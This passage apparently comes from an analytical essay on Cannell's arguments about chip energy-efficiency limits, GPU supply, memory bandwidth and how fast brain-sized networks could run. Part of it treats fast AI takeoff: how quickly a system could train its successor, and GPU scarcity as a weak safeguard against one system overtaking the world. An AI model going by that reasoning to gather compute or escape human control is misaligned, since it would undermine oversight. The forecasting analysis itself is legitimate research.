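A critic of Cannell illustrated the point with the sine function. To get an answer in two clock cycles, a chip would have to look it up in a huge table, but with 200 cycles it could calculate the answer using almost no memory. The brain may use the equivalent of huge tables because it has no time for long calculations.

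Cannell replied that a modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and doing one operation at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. AI systems run on GPUs because GPUs do many operations in parallel. Reasoning models have since shown that serial work has some value, because they often solve harder problems by writing thousands of tokens one after another. But each token takes a large parallel calculation, so the models' success doesn't show that serial machines need fewer operations overall.

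### How much more efficient present chips can become

Landauer's limit is far above what present chip technology is likely to reach. Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit for chips built from ordinary transistors. Nearly all the energy of an operation goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

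They used 4-bit operations, which take less energy than longer ones, and estimated a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches or wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

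In the middle of these ranges, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving only one of them would save at most half the energy. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They assume energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits. An H100 does 1.4 × 10¹², so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

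Forethought's 200-fold figure comes from this. It is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 40 or as high as 1,000. Forethought's other estimate, of 6.5 orders of magnitude, is optimistic because it allows only 10 bit erasures for an 8-bit operation, while Ho and colleagues assume that at least 30 transistors switch for a simpler 4-bit one.

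The estimate covers arithmetic and the short wires around it, but largely leaves out reading from separate memory. This matters a lot for language models, because fetching a weight takes far more energy than using it for one token. If an H100's arithmetic became 200 times more efficient but its memory stayed the same, the combined energy for arithmetic and memory reads would fall by less than 1% for a copy running alone and by about 40% for a batch of 128.

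Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible, analog and optical computing, as well as chips that compute inside their memory. Cannell expects chips of this last kind to become important because, much like the brain, they would not need to move weights. The 200-fold limit therefore applies to one kind of technology, and another kind might exceed it.

#### How quickly chips are approaching the limit

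If efficiency improves by 26% a year, doubling every three years, a 200-fold improvement takes about 23 years. Recent estimates of the rate are higher. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years.

The energy efficiency of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may have improved even faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the GPUs' power consumption has doubled only every 15 years. Combined with the growth in 16-bit speed, this implies that operations per joule have doubled about every 1.6 years. Part of that was a one-time gain from special circuits for AI arithmetic, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

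| Improvement per year | Basis | Years for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Doubling every three years | 23 |
| 29% | Long-run GPU trend cited by Ho and colleagues | 21 |
| 40% | Epoch AI's trend for leading AI chips | 16 |
| 55% | Implied by Del Sozzo and colleagues | 12 |

The 207-fold figure is measured from the H100, which came out in 2022. At 40% a year, chips would have improved nearly fourfold by late 2026, with about a 54-fold gain left, and would reach the limit around 2038. With the factor of five either way, the date could be anywhere from about 2033 to 2043. Progress would probably slow before then, as each further gain became harder.

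Cannell expected a smaller gain, predicting in 2022 that the energy efficiency of conventional GPUs would improve by less than another factor of ten. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would pass a tenfold gain around 2028, so the next few years will test the prediction.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, which supports Cannell's view of the bottleneck. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because chips also use more power than they used to, bandwidth per watt has doubled about every four years. The newest chips have done better than this trend. Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs have 6.6 times the bandwidth of the H100, which came out only four years earlier.

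If efficiency gains run out, companies can still build more chips. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could support about 300,000 times as many chips as there were in early 2025. That is far more than the remaining 200-fold gain in efficiency, but reaching it would take an enormous amount of construction.

### What has happened since 2023

Cannell's figure of fewer than a million high-end GPUs is far out of date. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million, more than Cannell's estimate for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs by one supplier, Broadcom, reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

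According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite a projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents.

This changes Cannell's calculation of takeoff speed. At full speed, 20 million H100s could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a day. Even if a human-level system took 10²⁶ operations to train, these chips could train the next level in about 14 hours instead of ten days. OpenAI could train it in about a week with its own chips at the end of 2025, without hacking or renting anyone else's. Real training would take longer, because chips don't reach their full rated speed and the company also needs them for other work.

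The number of GPUs was therefore a weak safeguard that lasted less than three years. Cannell expected growth to weaken it, but argued that the rest of the world would also become more capable and so harder for one system to overtake. The argument that the stock of GPUs can't be multiplied in days has held up better. The stock grew more than tenfold, but this took companies years of ordering chips and building data centres.

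Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a total memory bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, and that this total is growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. By Cannell's estimate, a brain-sized network needs about 100 terabytes a second, so the total would be enough for around 700,000 such networks if none shared weights, and for many more if they did.

Cannell also doubted that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, would do much to ease the memory problem on GPUs. Larger memories and faster links have eased it anyway. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200 when each agent has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's work. The GB300's advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller.

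When Epoch AI tested the calculation on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects the next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain.

### How large a brain-equivalent network must be

Whether AI can think much faster than people depends on how large a network it needs. The next table shows how fast GB300 racks could run networks of three sizes if they had to read all the weights at each step. The last column assumes that the GPUs reach 30% of their rated bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's benchmarks of Kimi K2.5. Communication delays would lower the speeds further, especially for the smallest network.

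| Weights (terabytes) | Racks needed | Steps per second at rated bandwidth | Steps per second at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 58 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 576 | 173 |

At 30% of rated bandwidth, a 100-terabyte network would run at about the speed of human thought, as Cannell argued. A 1-terabyte network would run about 20 times as fast. The table also shows that Cannell's change from 100 to 10 terabytes matters a lot, since a single rack can hold the smaller network.

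In 2022, Cannell expected language models to need slightly more than 10¹⁴ parameters to match people on a wide range of tests. Storing that many parameters at 8 bits each would take about 100 terabytes. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 3% as many.

OpenAI keeps the size of GPT-5.6 Sol secret, but the model very probably has far fewer than 10¹⁴ parameters. Even at 4 bits each, 10¹⁴ parameters would fill more than 1,100 of the Cerebras wafers on which OpenAI runs the fast version of the model. At the price that Xie and colleagues give, the wafers for a single instance would cost over $500 million.

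GPT-5.6 Sol is also close to the best public models. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave it 162 on an index of general capabilities, compared with 166 for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol can write up to 750 tokens a second, about 90 times the speed of human thought. If models like this count as equivalent to a brain, Cannell was wrong that more hardware would bring more minds but not faster ones.

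The speed advantage over a person is less than 90-fold because models often use more tokens than a person would for the same work. If GPT-5.6 Sol uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did on software tasks, it would do those tasks about 3 to 27 times as fast as a person, not counting time spent waiting for programs to run.

Cannell could still be right if matching a person in every respect takes a much larger network. People can control a body, make sense of what they see over many years, and keep learning from experience. Nobody knows how many parameters an AI system would need to do all of that.

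Learning could matter even more than size. Cannell expects human-level AI to need continual training, and the brain learns by changing its own synapses. If each copy of a model had to change its weights as it worked, the copies could no longer share them. For Llama 3 70B at 50 tokens a second, reading the weights would then take about 650 watts per copy, instead of about 5 watts when 128 copies share them in a batch. A company could avoid most of this extra power use by storing what each copy learned as text, or as a small set of changes to weights that the copies still shared.
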